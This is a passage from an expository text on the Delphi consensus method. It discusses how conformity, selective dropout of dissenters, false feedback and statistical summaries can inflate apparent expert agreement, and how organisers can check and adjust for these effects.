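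Few organisers make stability the condition for stopping. Schifano and Niederberger found that 9% of the studies they reviewed did this, while 30% stopped after a preset number of rounds and 46% gave no clear reason for stopping.

### What conformity can do to an index

In *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015) used a computer simulation to find out how much a consensus index depends on the panel rather than the subject. In the first round, each simulated expert rated every question at random from 1 to 10, with all ten ratings equally likely, so the ratings reflected no knowledge of the subject.

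Before the second round, the program looked for clusters, meaning ranges of three neighbouring ratings that held many of the answers. The fullest range was always a cluster, and another counted if it held a large enough fraction of that number. Each expert then moved towards the average of the nearest cluster:

new rating = GCI × cluster average + (1 − GCI) × old rating

with the result rounded to a whole number. The program repeated this for the third round. GCI stands for Group Conformity Index, which runs from 0 for an expert who never moves to 1 for an expert who goes straight to the cluster's average. At 0.5, an expert who answered 9 and whose nearest cluster averages 7 would move to 8. This is DeGroot's weighted averaging again, with a cluster in place of individual colleagues.

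Birko and colleagues varied one feature at a time: the number of questions from 6 to 40, the number of experts from 6 to 50, and the conformity index from 0 to 1. When they weren't varying a feature, they fixed it at 12 questions, 20 experts or a conformity index of 0.5. They ran each setting 1,000 times and took the median value of each consensus index. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest of those medians.

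| Index | What it measures | Questions | Experts | Conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | Matching pairs, corrected for chance | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.504 |
| Conger's kappa | The same, with another correction | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.501 |
| Pairwise agreement | Pairs giving the same rating | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.480 |
| Mode | Experts giving the commonest rating | 0.004 | 0.116 | 0.429 |
| Clustered pairwise agreement | Pairs in the same cluster | 0.004 | 0.072 | 0.268 |
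| De Moivre index | Questions with a unanimous answer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.250 |
| Clustered mode | Experts in the largest cluster | 0.008 | 0.130 | 0.200 |
| Extremity version of clustered pairwise agreement | Pairs together at the same end of the scale | 0.005 | 0.021 | 0.087 |
| Interquartile range, divided by 9 | Width of the middle half | 0.000 | 0.396 | 0.083 |

The gaps are reported without a plus or minus sign, but the direction of several can be worked out. At a conformity of 0 the ratings stay random, and two random ratings on a ten-point scale match one time in ten. Pairwise agreement therefore starts at about 0.10, so a gap of 0.48 must be a rise, to nearly 0.6. Fleiss' kappa starts near zero and can't fall much below it with twenty experts, so it must have risen to about 0.5. Its correction for chance agreement doesn't remove the effect of conformity. The De Moivre index rose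 from about zero to a quarter, which means that experts who started with random ratings ended up unanimous on three of the twelve questions.

Conformity hardly affected the interquartile range, with a gap of about three-quarters of a point on the original scale. This is probably because the simulated experts moved to the *nearest* cluster, so high conformity can pack them into tight groups that remain far apart, as with the two camps on lorries. The number of experts affected the range much more, with a gap of about 3.6 points, so it is risky to compare the interquartile range of a panel of eight with that of a panel of forty.

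Despite its name, the Group Conformity Index measures only how far people move, whether a rationale persuaded them or they wanted to fit in. Birko and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't simulate the effect of written feedback. Their random first round is also an extreme case, since real experts usually know something about the subject. But they showed that a panel can produce a high index without any knowledge, so a high index alone isn't evidence of genuine agreement.

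### What to ask the organisers for

Organisers help readers most by publishing how many panellists gave each answer, and how many gave none, in every round. Readers can use these counts to calculate most of the measures above, try a different threshold, and see whether the panel split into two camps. They can't do any of this with only a median and an interquartile range from the last round.

Readers also need each person's answers linked across rounds under a code that conceals the name. In Kalaian and Kasim's invented ratings, ten of the eleven experts changed their answers between rounds, which the two rounds' distributions alone would not have revealed. Linked answers also show whether a narrower range came from many small changes or from four holdouts giving way at once. On a small panel, readers may be able to identify people despite the code, particularly if the organisers also publish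 each person's profession. The organisers could instead let an independent analyst see the linked answers under a duty of confidentiality.

Organisers should record the consensus threshold before the first answers arrive. Otherwise the organisers of the inspection panel could see 75% agreement and then choose the 70% threshold. In Schifano and Niederberger's sample, only 36% of the studies reported defining consensus in advance, and 61% did not report when they had defined it. The record needs to include the rating scale and which ratings count as agreement, as well as the percentage.

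The organisers should also justify the threshold, since setting it early doesn't make it sensible. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting consensus studies, asks for this justification and notes that there is no gold standard. It suggests that a panel may want a high level of agreement where mistakes could do severe harm, as with infection control in surgery, and a lower one for research priorities. By that reasoning, a simple majority would be a very weak basis for declaring superintelligence safe.

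Kalaian and Kasim recommend dropping a question from later rounds once it passes, which saves the panellists time. Schifano and Niederberger object that nobody can then check whether the agreement was stable. On the twelve-person panel, dropping the statement after its unanimous second round would have hidden the change that followed.

In *Improving design choices in Delphi studies in medicine* (2020), Veugelers, Gaakeer and colleagues asked a Dutch panel of twenty emergency physicians to set minimum standards for emergency departments, with a consensus threshold of 70%. A question that had already passed went back to the whole panel if two panellists gave similar reasons for reopening it. If a question had not passed after four rounds and there were no major shifts or suggested changes, the organisers accepted that there was no consensus.

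All twenty physicians answered in all eight rounds and in a final confirmation round. The organisers had picked committed people and reminded them often, which other panels may find hard to copy. Veugelers and colleagues also warn that, with extra rounds, even holdouts can tire of discussing the same question and drift towards the mean.

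## Checking whether the dissenters left

Tired holdouts can also stop answering. If enough of them do, a panel can pass its consensus threshold although nobody has changed an answer.

Suppose 100 experts say whether they agree with a statement. In the first round, 70 agree and 30 disagree, so agreement falls short of the organisers' 75% threshold. In the second round, 90% of those who agreed answer again, but only 60% of those who disagreed do. Everyone who answers repeats their first answer.

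| | First round | Left | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 70 | 7 | 63 |
| Disagree | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 19 | 81 |
| Agreement | 70% | | 78% |

The organisers can now announce a consensus, since 63 of 81 is 78%.

When nobody changes their answer, the final percentage depends on two quantities:

final agreement = a / (a + (1 − a) × r)

Here a is the share who agreed in the first round, and r is the dissenters' rate of staying divided by the other panellists' rate. In the example, r is 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds, so agreement is 0.7/0.9, or 78%. The formula doesn't include the total number of leavers. If half of each group had left, the panel would have lost 50 people, but r would be 1 and agreement would still be 70%. If 90% of the supporters stay, agreement reaches 75% when the dissenters' rate of staying falls to 70%.

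Organisers nevertheless tend to judge the danger by the total share of members who leave. *Developing a Core Outcome Set and a Core Outcome Measurement Set*, the plan for a panel on physical restraint in intensive care, describes a loss of up to 20% as generally acceptable. *Determining Possible Professionals and Respective Roles and Responsibilities* reports on an elder-abuse panel that kept 81% of its members between rounds, and concludes that the risk of overstated agreement was fairly low. The invented panel above also kept 81%. A 20% loss can do more damage than that panel's loss did. If 60 of 100 experts agree and 20 dissenters leave, agreement rises from 60% to 75%.

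Organisers can also leave dissenters out of a question without anyone quitting the panel. *Consensus of potential modifiable prognostic factors for persistent pain* describes a panel on neck pain that agreed unanimously about whether patients could change certain risk factors. The organisers had put that question only to the panellists who already thought the factors mattered, and acknowledged that the others would probably have answered differently.

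### Whether dissenters leave more often

Many Delphi researchers say that dissenters are more likely to leave, but few have measured it. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, cited Bardecki (1984) when noting that panellists tend to drop out after each round. They wrote that the forecast should improve if the worst panellists leave, but that those who leave might simply be the busiest or the most impatient, and that only further research could settle the question. If the dissenters who leave are badly informed, the panel's estimate becomes more accurate, but its consensus still looks broader than it was.

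Much of the later discussion comes from research on core outcome sets, which are agreed lists of what every clinical trial on a condition should measure. Sinha, Smyth and Williamson (2011), in *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure*, warned that people with minority opinions "may be more likely to drop out" and that the final results would then overstate the consensus. They offered this as a reasonable concern and did not test it. They could not have tested it with the 15 studies they reviewed, because only 11 reported how many first-round panellists completed the final round, and none gave the results for every outcome in every round.

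Schifano and Niederberger still called dropout under-researched in 2025, and found that the organisers of most panels didn't discuss why people had left. But Belton, Wright and colleagues write in *Delphi with feedback of rationales* that dissenters are more likely to leave where attrition is high, citing a 2019 paper by Humphrey-Murto and de Wit. Belton and colleagues' own experiment measured workload and did not follow people who left.

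Figures for overall dropout from outcome-set panels are easier to find. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to developing these sets, gives examples ranging from no loss on a panel of fewer than ten known experts to 17% on a panel of twelve. A much larger survey on surgery for oesophageal cancer began with 126 professionals and 185 patients, and lost 15% of the professionals and 17% of the patients between its first two rounds. The balance between the two groups therefore hardly changed, but the patients who left may still have wanted different outcomes from those who stayed.

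In other panels the balance changes a great deal. *National priority setting partnership using a Delphi consensus process* reports on a British panel that ranked research questions about newborn babies. It lost 53.9% of its parents and former patients, 47.5% of its nurses and allied health professionals, and 13.7% of its doctors and researchers, so the ratio of doctors and researchers to parents and former patients nearly doubled. In the last round the clinical groups agreed more with one another than with the parents and patients. Attrition can be selective even if nobody leaves because they disagree. The parents may all have left because they were looking after children, but their absence still removed a distinct set of priorities.

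*Defining Quality Standards for Intensive Home Based Treatment Programs for Youth* comes closest to a negative result. It describes a panel that set standards for treating young people with severe emotional disorders at home. Of the 74 people who answered the first round, 38 completed the second. The organisers compared the first-round ratings of the two groups and found no significant differences.

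This is only limited reassurance, because the comparison could have missed differences large enough to carry a panel over its consensus threshold. The organisers tested many ratings at once, so they used a strict significance level of 0.001. With 38 stayers and 36 leavers, a difference had to reach about 0.8 of a standard deviation to be statistically significant. On a yes-or-no question with 70% support, this means a gap of roughly 35 percentage points.

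A check can also miss dissenters if it compares only average scores. *STrengthening the Reporting Of Pharmacogenetic Studies* describes a panel on reporting standards for genetic drug studies. The organisers averaged each panellist's scores across all the first-round items, then plotted the averages within each professional group, separating people who returned from those who didn't. This would show whether the people who left had generally given lower scores. It would miss a panellist who rated half the items very high and half very low, because their average would match that of someone who rated everything in the middle.

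*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* does report a gap between people who quit and people who finished, though in a survey of the public rather than a Delphi panel. Participants saw either a message about scientific consensus or a control message. Those who quit directly after a consensus message estimated the consensus at 78 to 79% on average, against 84 to 85% among those who finished. On a related measure of perceived agreement, the leavers averaged 75 to 77% and the finishers 83%.

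How much a gap like this distorts a result depends on how many people leave:

inflation = share who left × (stayers' first-round average − leavers' first-round average)

If 19% of a panel leaves and the gap is 8 points, the average rises by only 1.5 points. In the worked example the gap is 41 points, so the same loss raises agreement by nearly 8 points. When the gap is modest and few panelists leave, dropout matters little unless the result is very close to the threshold.

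### Why panellists leave

*The COMET Handbook* lists ordinary causes of dropout: holidays, a long questionnaire, a long wait between rounds, and recruiting people with no particular tie to the project. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned*, a comparison of surveys and Delphi studies, adds that people who drop out may have less time, less interest in the topic or more dissenting views. These causes can overlap, because dissenters have more work to do when organisers ask outliers to defend their answers.

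Belton and colleagues tested whether reading other people's rationales is too much work. They recruited 252 people online and gave each ten yes-or-no forecasting questions. After answering, each participant saw the answers and rationales of a simulated group, in which twice as many people disagreed with them as agreed. The group size, including the participant, was 7, 10, 13, 16 or 19. Participants then rated their workload on NASA's scale from 0 to 100.

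The median workload rating was 53, which is about normal for computer work, and it did not rise with group size. In groups of 19, participants who read varied rationales rated the workload about seven points higher than those who read the same few arguments in different words. So people on a panel of ordinary size probably won't leave merely because they are shown reasons. But these participants did everything in one session, whereas a Delphi panellist may have to come back weeks later for a third questionnaire.

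Feeling unheard is harder to detect. Belton and colleagues cite an experiment by Boje and Murnighan in which members of eleven-person groups felt less free to communicate their ideas than members of smaller groups, but enjoyed the task as much. Sinha and colleagues thought the feeling common enough to suggest that organisers write to panellists at the start, asking them not to leave just because they think the others disagree with them and explaining that, if they did, the results would overstate agreement.

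In the climate survey, however, seeing a consensus message doesn't seem to have driven people away. The two groups shown one lost 267 and 296 people directly afterwards, while the control group lost 368 at the same point. Members of the public have less at stake in a survey than experts have in a professional dispute, so this is only mild evidence about Delphi panels.

A tired dissenter can also stay and give in. Schifano and Niederberger list both quitting and siding with the majority to end the survey as ways experts may save effort. So a panel can lose its dissent even if nobody drops out. Veugelers and colleagues used up to four reminders and two phone calls per round to get a full response, and this persistence could make a tired dissenter look for the quickest way to finish.

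The neck-pain panel's organisers suspected that agreement on some factors after the second round, at 87.5% to 91.7%, was too high. They suggested that dissenters might have left, that others might have agreed out of fatigue, and that reopening only the questions with 60 to 70% agreement might have affected the figures. They could not tell how much each had contributed.

Asking leavers for their reasons is a start. *Beyond the canvas* reports that nine of 120 experts on artistic giftedness did not complete the second round. Five mentioned lack of time, three gave personal reasons and one had lost interest. None mentioned disagreement. But these are replies to the people running the study, and "no time" is a polite thing to say to them. More specific exit questions would separate the causes better:

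- Did you read the summary of the group's answers before you stopped? Someone who never opened it can't have left because of what it contained.
- How long did the last questionnaire take, and how long would you have been willing to spend? This tests for workload.
- Did the summary represent your reasons fairly, and did you think another answer from you could affect the result? This tests for feeling unheard.
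- Would you answer only the main question now, if it took one minute? A busy person will probably accept, while someone who has lost faith in the panel may refuse.

The last question also recovers some of the missing answers. Organisers should also ask the people who stayed the first three questions. If stayers complain about the length as often as leavers do, length is a poor explanation of who left. Someone outside the organising team should collect the replies, because a panellist may not want to tell the organisers that they ignored her. Some leavers won't answer the exit questions, so organisers will still have to analyse the votes with some answers missing.

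### Five ways to allow for missing answers

The simplest check is to compare the first-round answers of leavers and stayers. In the worked example, 63 of the 81 stayers (78%) had agreed in the first round, against 7 of the 19 leavers (37%). This check requires linking each participant's answers across rounds, and *Core outcome research measures in anal cancer (CORMAC)* describes a plan to number participants for this purpose. The comparison assumes that the leavers still held their first-round views when they left. It also leaves out people who refused the original invitation, since they have no first-round answers.

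With 100 experts, a gap of 41 points is very unlikely to arise by chance. On a panel of 20, a significance test can miss the same problem. Suppose 14 agree and six disagree, and then one supporter and two dissenters leave. Agreement rises from 70% to 76%, which crosses the threshold, but Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives p = 0.20. Organisers of small panels shouldn't rely on a non-significant result to rule out this problem.

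Next, they can recompute the convergence using only people who completed every round. Of the 81 who did so in the example, 78% agreed in the first round and 78% in the second. Agreement among them didn't rise, so the whole increase from 70% came from dropout. Because this calculation compares the same people across rounds, it measures how far the stayers moved without any assumption about leavers. It can't show what the original panel would have concluded, because using 78% for that would assume that leavers and stayers held the same views, which the first check showed to be false.

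The comparison is more complicated when people can join late or miss a round and return. *Development of a checklist of standard items for processing individual participant data* is a plan for a panel on clinical-trial data. The organisers will invite everyone to the second round, whether or not they answered the first. They expect this to reduce false consensus because panellists who missed the first round can still take part. They also plan to check whether the final list would change if they counted only people who answered the first round, only those who answered the second, or only those who answered both.

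A third option is to carry each leaver's last answer forward into the final round. The seven supporters and twelve dissenters who left then count again, and agreement is 70 out of 100, below the threshold. This assumes that nobody who left would have changed their mind after seeing the feedback, which is a fair guess in the example because none of the stayers changed theirs. If a strong rationale had persuaded most of the remaining dissenters, carrying answers forward would probably understate agreement, because the leavers never had the chance to read that rationale. Carried-forward answers also make a panel look more stable than it was, so organisers should leave them out when measuring stability.

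Worst-case bounds can be calculated without guessing how the leavers would have voted. Agreement among all 100 panelists could range from 63%, if all 19 leavers would have disagreed, to 82%, if all 19 would have agreed, so we can't tell from the vote whether the full panel reached 75%. This assumes only that each leaver would have given one of the two answers and that the stayers would have answered the same way had the others remained.

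These bounds are wide, but the organisers can also work out how many of the 19 leavers would have had to agree for the panel to reach 75 out of 100. It needed 12. Only seven of the leavers had agreed in the first round, so at least five of the 12 dissenters who left would have had to change sides. That is hard to believe, because none of the 18 dissenters who stayed changed theirs.

A reader can also calculate how much agreement among the remaining panellists would have guaranteed 75% agreement in the original panel. Since 81% stayed, about 93% of them (75/81) would have had to agree. In the home-treatment panel, 38 of the original 74 members stayed, so even if all of them had agreed, they would have made up only 51% of the original panel, which is too few to guarantee the threshold.

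For numerical estimates, the median has useful bounds but the range may not. If the four outlying engineers leave the bridge panel, the five remaining answers run from 35 to 60 years. The median of all nine must lie between those figures. It would be 35 if the four missing answers were all low and 60 if they were all high. The full range has no upper limit, because a missing engineer could have written any number of years.

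Finally, organisers can weight each remaining answer by one divided by that person's estimated probability of staying. If a panellist had an estimated 50% chance of staying, her answer counts twice, once for herself and once for a similar person who left. The organisers estimate these probabilities from what they know about everyone at the start, such as first-round answers, profession and how long the questionnaire took. The method assumes that leavers would have answered like stayers who resembled them in those respects. This assumption fails if the dissenters with the strongest objections left and the organisers never asked how strongly anyone felt. The method is also unreliable on a small panel. If five of six dissenters leave, the weighted result depends heavily on the one who stayed, whose answer now counts for six.

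## Testing whether the group's number alone moves panellists

If a panel's answers converge and nobody has left, some panellists must have changed their answers. Ordinary panels rarely show why they did. Even careless answering can look like convergence, because almost any second answer is nearer the middle than an extreme first one.

To isolate the effect of the group's number, some researchers have collected genuine first-round answers, sent back an invented summary as if it were real, and checked whether panellists then moved toward it. Clearer wording and corrected mistakes don't give anyone a reason to move toward an invented figure. If panellists do so anyway, and the figure came without rationales, the figure itself is the likely cause.

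### Three panels that saw false results

In 1971, the education researchers Cyphert and Gant described an early case from a large Delphi panel they were using to choose goals for the University of Virginia's School of Education. They included a bogus goal among the real ones, and the panellists at first rated it below average. After Cyphert and Gant reported back a falsely high rating, the panellists rated the goal well above average, though not among their top ten. The experiment is better evidence that the false rating moved the panellists than of how long the effect lasted.

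Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975), in *The Delphi Method: Techniques and Applications*, followed a smaller panel for four rounds. Its 21 members met in class periods and set priorities for an imaginary transport project by rating nine goals, such as safety and mobility, on a nine-point scale of importance. After each round they saw a histogram of everyone's ratings and the average.

The organisers falsified one histogram, which showed the ratings for the goal of keeping operating and construction costs low. They chose this goal because its first-round ratings agreed fairly well and they expected the altered result to surprise people. The false histogram put the group's average well below the true one and came without written reasons.

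In the second round, some panellists lowered their ratings. Scheibe and colleagues measured change by comparing the histograms from successive rounds. For this goal, the change was equivalent to 38% of the panel, so at least eight of the 21 panellists must have changed their ratings. For the other eight goals, it was between 2% and 29%.

The panellists then saw the genuine second-round results, and their third-round ratings largely recovered. Scheibe and colleagues thought the panellists had compared the genuine second-round average with the false first-round one and concluded that the group was raising the goal's priority. People who had lowered their ratings could now return to their original view without being far from the average.

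The recovery wasn't complete, but it is hard to say how much of the effect remained. The average rating for costs was 6.14 in the first round and 5.86 in the fourth, which took place five days after the third. That fall of 0.28 points is small compared with some of the changes for goals that the organisers hadn't manipulated, such as the rise of 0.90 for protecting the recreational and social environment, although costs was the only goal whose average fell.

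The histograms suggest that a larger shift remained. They changed by the equivalent of eight people between the first and second rounds, but only three between the second and third, so the third-round histogram must still have differed from the first by the equivalent of at least five people, nearly a quarter of the panel.

Comparing one goal with eight others is a weak control, because opinions about costs might have shifted anyway. Bradley Nelson used a better design in a study published in 1978. He gave two groups of thirty US Air Force officers the same thirty factual statements. Each group saw false statistics for a different fifteen statements and true statistics for the rest, so every statement had one group with false feedback and one with true feedback. He ran a similar test on questions of value with other officers.

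Nelson moved a high proportion of the answers to where he wanted them, and extra rounds made the manipulation more successful. The transport panel's answers recovered, but those panellists saw genuine results after a single false histogram. A false figure probably has much less influence once true figures replace it.

The effect has appeared in more than one group of participants. O'Brien (1978), in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*, cited three experiments with fictitious first-round results, and in all three the second-round average moved toward the false feedback. Some of these may be among the experiments described above, so they shouldn't be added to the count. He concluded that a Delphi panel could be used to guide opinion as well as collect it.

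### Sackman's attack on Delphi consensus

The most severe criticism of the method came from inside RAND. Harold Sackman, an information scientist who had trained as a psychologist, reviewed about 150 Delphi studies. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), he called conventional Delphi "an unreliable and scientifically unvalidated technique in principle and probably in practice". He expanded on this in a book the following year.

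Sackman (1975), in *Delphi Critique*, argued that only the first round contains independent opinions. After that, panellists see the median and know that the organisers will publish a median as the panel's best estimate, which in effect tells them the correct answer. Having to justify outlying answers adds to the pressure to conform, as does the prospect of another tedious questionnaire if the holdouts don't move. The organisers then present the narrower range as reasoned agreement.

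He called the result "specious consensus". He defined authentic consensus as people agreeing because they have gained information, argued against one another's positions and come to understand the issues better. This is close to genuine agreement, though he put more weight on open argument. He thought Delphi suppressed such argument by filtering every comment through the organisers.

His main comparison was with an experiment that the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif published in 1936. A fixed point of light in a completely dark room appears to drift, because the eye has nothing to compare it with. Sherif asked people to estimate how far the light moved. When they judged alone, their typical estimates differed considerably. When they then judged in groups of two or three and heard one another's answers, their estimates converged within three sessions, although the light had never moved.

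Sackman found the resemblance between Sherif's results and Delphi "startling", since Delphi panels also converge mostly after the first feedback and converge little further after three or four rounds. The comparison shows that people can converge when there is nothing to learn, but it is less useful for explaining why panellists converge on questions that have answers. Unlike Delphi panellists, Sherif's participants also heard one another answer aloud.

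Another of his examples involved no group opinion. In a 1938 study, the psychologist Douglas McGregor asked people to predict the next year's membership of the US Communist Party. One group of 246 answered first without figures, and again after seeing figures five times too high for the previous five years. A separate group saw the correct figures, which put membership at about 35,000.

| What people had seen | Range of the middle half of predictions | Share predicting 30,000 to 40,000 |
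|---|---|---|
| No figures | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 5% |
| Correct figures | 33,000 to 38,000 | 83% |
| Figures five times too high | 160,000 to 180,000 | 0.8% |

Before seeing the false figures, 30% of the 246 participants predicted a million members or more. Afterwards nobody did, and the average prediction was 172,000. Sackman compared this to a second Delphi round and warned that an organiser can easily manipulate panellists who know little about the subject.

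He also doubted that panellists thought hard enough to form firm opinions. When he served on a Bell Canada panel, he timed himself answering its 207 questions about future communication services. The instructions suggested that an hour would be enough, and he took 65 minutes, or 19 seconds per question. He told the organisers that he had no confidence in his answers. Panellists who answer this quickly have little reason to keep their forecasts when the group's median differs.

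His criticism extended beyond conformity to vague questions, unexplained choices of experts and missing measures of error. He also cited studies in which laypeople gave much the same answers as experts. He recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had established its principles. But he acknowledged that he had concentrated on those principles and had not surveyed all the method's applications, so he thought the evidence suggested, but did not prove, that most Delphi results were unreliable.

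### The defence and the later verdict

Delphi's supporters replied quickly, and in 1975 *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, the field's main journal, devoted an issue to responses. OBrien reports that Helmer dismissed the critique as a "singularly vituperative attack" based almost entirely on misconception. But Helmer accepted that many criticisms of Delphi were justified and that researchers knew too little about collecting expert judgement.

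Peter Goldschmidt argued in the same journal that Sackman had confused the method with bad applications of it. A careless organiser can write vague questions for any kind of survey. This is a reasonable answer to the complaints about questionnaires and the choice of experts, but not to the one about conformity. Statistical feedback is part of the method, so panellists still see the group's median when a careful organiser reports it accurately.

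Joseph Coates defended Delphi for making participants think about complicated issues and question their assumptions, rather than for producing a highly reliable consensus. That may be a good reason to hold a panel, but it isn't a reason to rely on the final number. Defending Delphi this way also means giving up the claim that the narrowing of estimates means anything.

Dalkey had already offered a more direct defence. He argued that a statistical summary *reduces* the pressure to conform, because the organisers can calculate a group answer from whatever opinions remain and nobody has to give in for the panel to finish. He was right in principle, since a panel can end with a wide range of answers and still have a median. But the defence fails when the organisers set a consensus threshold and run more rounds until the panel meets it, because holdouts then prevent the panel from finishing.

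O'Brien found the evidence insufficient in 1978, after Delphi had been in use for a quarter of a century. The results that troubled him included two studies in which convergence tended to decay as the time between rounds grew. Fred Woudenberg reviewed the quantitative research again in *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991) and reached a conclusion close to the critique's. He found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgements, or that its consensus came from spreading information among the panellists. He took the existing data to suggest that consensus came mainly from group pressure to conform, transmitted through the statistical feedback.

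Some researchers doubted that the existing studies were good enough to settle the dispute. Rowe and Wright (1996) noted that much of the criticism of Delphi had concerned the poor conduct of early panels and the shortage of tests of the method's validity. But they and their colleagues had also criticised the methods of more recent tests, and a poor test is weak evidence whether its results favour Delphi or not.

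Woudenberg concludes that the statistical summary produces most of the convergence, and that it does so through pressure to conform. The false-feedback experiments at least show that a summary without reasons can produce a good deal of convergence. They provide much less support for the claim about pressure, because they recorded where people moved their estimates but not why.

### True numbers from different groups

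More recent studies have examined numerical feedback without deceiving panellists. Barrios and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus in the Delphi method: What makes a decision change?*, found that health professionals on a panel were more likely to change their answers when the feedback showed a large majority against them.

Conformity pressure would produce this pattern, since disagreeing with nine people out of ten is more uncomfortable than disagreeing with six. But sensible deference would produce it too, because agreement among nine experts is better evidence than agreement among six. Ordinary error would also produce it, because a panellist who has misread a question is likely to end up in a very small minority and will change the answer after rereading the question.

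Randomised trials can rule out some of these explanations because chance determines which numbers each panellist sees. Brookes, Macefield, Williamson and colleagues (2016) ran three such trials inside panels that were choosing core outcomes or essential information for patients. Patients and health professionals rated each item from 1 to 9. Before the second round, half saw ratings only from their own group (patients or professionals), while the other half saw both groups' ratings, shown separately.

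People in the two halves changed their ratings about equally often and by about the same amount. But patients and professionals who had seen only their own group's ratings agreed on whether to keep 65 to 82% of the items, depending on the panel, while those who had seen both groups' ratings agreed on 74 to 94%. Between 3 and 22% of the items would have stayed on the list under one kind of feedback but not the other.

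Suppose patients rate tiredness after surgery 8 on average, while professionals rate it 5. If each group sees only its own average, outliers move toward 8 or 5 and the gap between the groups remains. If everyone sees both averages, some patients will lower their ratings and some professionals will raise theirs. If the organiser then reports better agreement between the groups, part of that improvement came from the decision to show them both averages.

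MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues (2018) ran a similar trial on a panel that rated 79 outcomes of prostate cancer treatment, adding a third kind of feedback that merged patients' and professionals' ratings into one summary. They found no evidence that the type of feedback affected later agreement. However, the two groups had agreed closely from the start, so there was little disagreement for any feedback to reduce.

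These trials don't identify the motive either. A patient may raise a rating because she thinks surgeons know which complications are dangerous, or because she doesn't like to contradict them. The trials do show that "the group's number" depends on which group the organisers choose to report.

### Why following a false number may be reasonable

A panellist who trusts the organisers has good reason to treat their figure as evidence. Suppose an engineer estimates that a bridge will last 80 years, and the organisers falsely tell her that twenty other engineers gave an average of 50. If she thinks that all 21 engineers are equally able and worked independently, her best estimate is the average of all their answers:

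(80 + 20 × 50) / 21 ≈ 51 years

She should move almost the whole way to the false figure, even if she feels no embarrassment or wish to fit in. If she suspects that the others all used the same handbook, she might count their twenty answers as only two independent ones, which would make her estimate (80 + 2 × 50) / 3, or 60 years. An engineer who moves from 80 to 65 has moved halfway to the false figure but has still given the others less weight than either calculation would.

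The distance that people move therefore doesn't measure conformity pressure. To infer pressure from it, researchers would need to compare it with how much weight each panellist thought the others deserved. None of the false-feedback experiments described here did this.

McGregor's study supports the innocent explanation better than it supports the point Sackman used it to make. His participants believed they were looking at past membership figures, not other people's opinions. They had no majority to please and no position to abandon, yet their predictions narrowed sharply around the wrong value. If false data can move predictions this way without a group, the same movement on a Delphi panel doesn't require group pressure.

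Shifts on questions of value are harder to explain this way. How many years a bridge will stand does not depend on anyone's preferences, so other people's estimates are plainly evidence about it. It is less obvious what a panellist learns about the importance of low costs from a histogram of other people's ratings. She might suspect that the others have thought of a consideration she missed, or that she has been using the scale differently. Still, false feedback shifted the transport panel's priorities and the Air Force officers' values as well as answers on matters of fact.

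Nelson also asked his officers how confident they were, and those who had seen false statistics became less confident overall, however confident they had been at first. This could mean that they treated the figures as evidence against their own answers, or that some of them wrote down numbers they didn't believe and then admitted they had little confidence in them.

The best hint of real pressure comes from the questionnaires that Scheibe and colleagues gave their panel before and after the exercise. Panellists who felt more united with the other participants changed their ratings somewhat more in the second round. Those who most often gave the group's most common rating in the third round were less satisfied with the process and found it harder to exchange ideas through the feedback. People convinced by good evidence would have little reason to be unhappy about it. The researchers worried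 that anonymity might even have made it easier for people to give in "only on paper" and return to their own views later.

With 21 people and many possible correlations, a few could easily have arisen by chance. The measure of conformity counted any answer that matched the most common rating, so a panellist who had held that rating from the start would have looked like a conformist. Scheibe and colleagues also could not tell whether conforming had made people dissatisfied or dissatisfied people had stopped arguing and gone along with the group.

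## Testing whether reasons move panellists, and whether they move toward the truth

Panellists can change their answers for poor reasons and still improve the panel's estimate. If the people who know least change their answers most, the group's answer moves toward those of the people who know more, whether the changes came from persuasion, deference or embarrassment. Delphi's supporters have relied on this argument since the 1960s. Researchers can test it with questions whose answers they already know or will soon learn.

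### How convergence could improve accuracy

Suppose ten engineers estimate how many lorries cross a bridge each year, in thousands. Four give answers that average 90 and six give answers that average 40, so the group mean is 60. After seeing that mean, the four keep their answers and the six move halfway toward it, to an average of 50, which raises the group mean to 66. If an automatic counter later records 100, the group's error has fallen from 40 to 34.

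In general,

shift in the group mean = c × h × (1 − h) × (H − S)

where h is the share of panellists who keep their answers, H is their average, S is the first-round average of those who move, and c is the fraction of the distance to the group mean that the movers cover. In the example this is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 50, or 6. The mean always shifts toward H, because the people who stand still give the others' answers no weight in DeGroot's averaging.

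The formula does not guarantee that H is correct. If the counter records 30, the same movement raises the group's error from 30 to 36, although the panel has converged just as much. The argument therefore assumes that panellists who keep their estimates are better informed than those who change them. Delphi researchers call this account the theory of errors.

### Dalkey's almanac questions

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports experiments that RAND ran in 1968 on students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. The students estimated figures they could not have known exactly, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. Between rounds, they saw the group's median and quartiles.

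Dalkey compared the first-round and second-round medians on 220 questions. The second was more accurate on 89, less accurate on 51 and unchanged on 80. In each of the eleven groups, at least as many medians improved as got worse. The gains were small, though, and he described them as less dramatic than the convergence.

Some of the improvement might have come from thinking about the questions a second time. To check this, Dalkey had two groups answer twenty questions again without any feedback. In the group that waited a day, nine medians improved and nine got worse. In the group that waited half an hour, four improved and seven got worse. Seeing the group's answers therefore seemed to matter, although when the group that had waited a day later received feedback, six medians improved and six got worse. But Rowe and Wright cite two later experiments, from 1982 and 1984, which suggested that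 feedback was no better than simply asking again, or even worse.

Dalkey's data fitted the theory of errors in one important respect, since the students who kept their answers had been more accurate in the first round than those who changed them. He called everyone who kept an answer a holdout, but most of them were already close to the median rather than dissenting from it. A student's chance of changing rose almost in proportion to their distance from the median.

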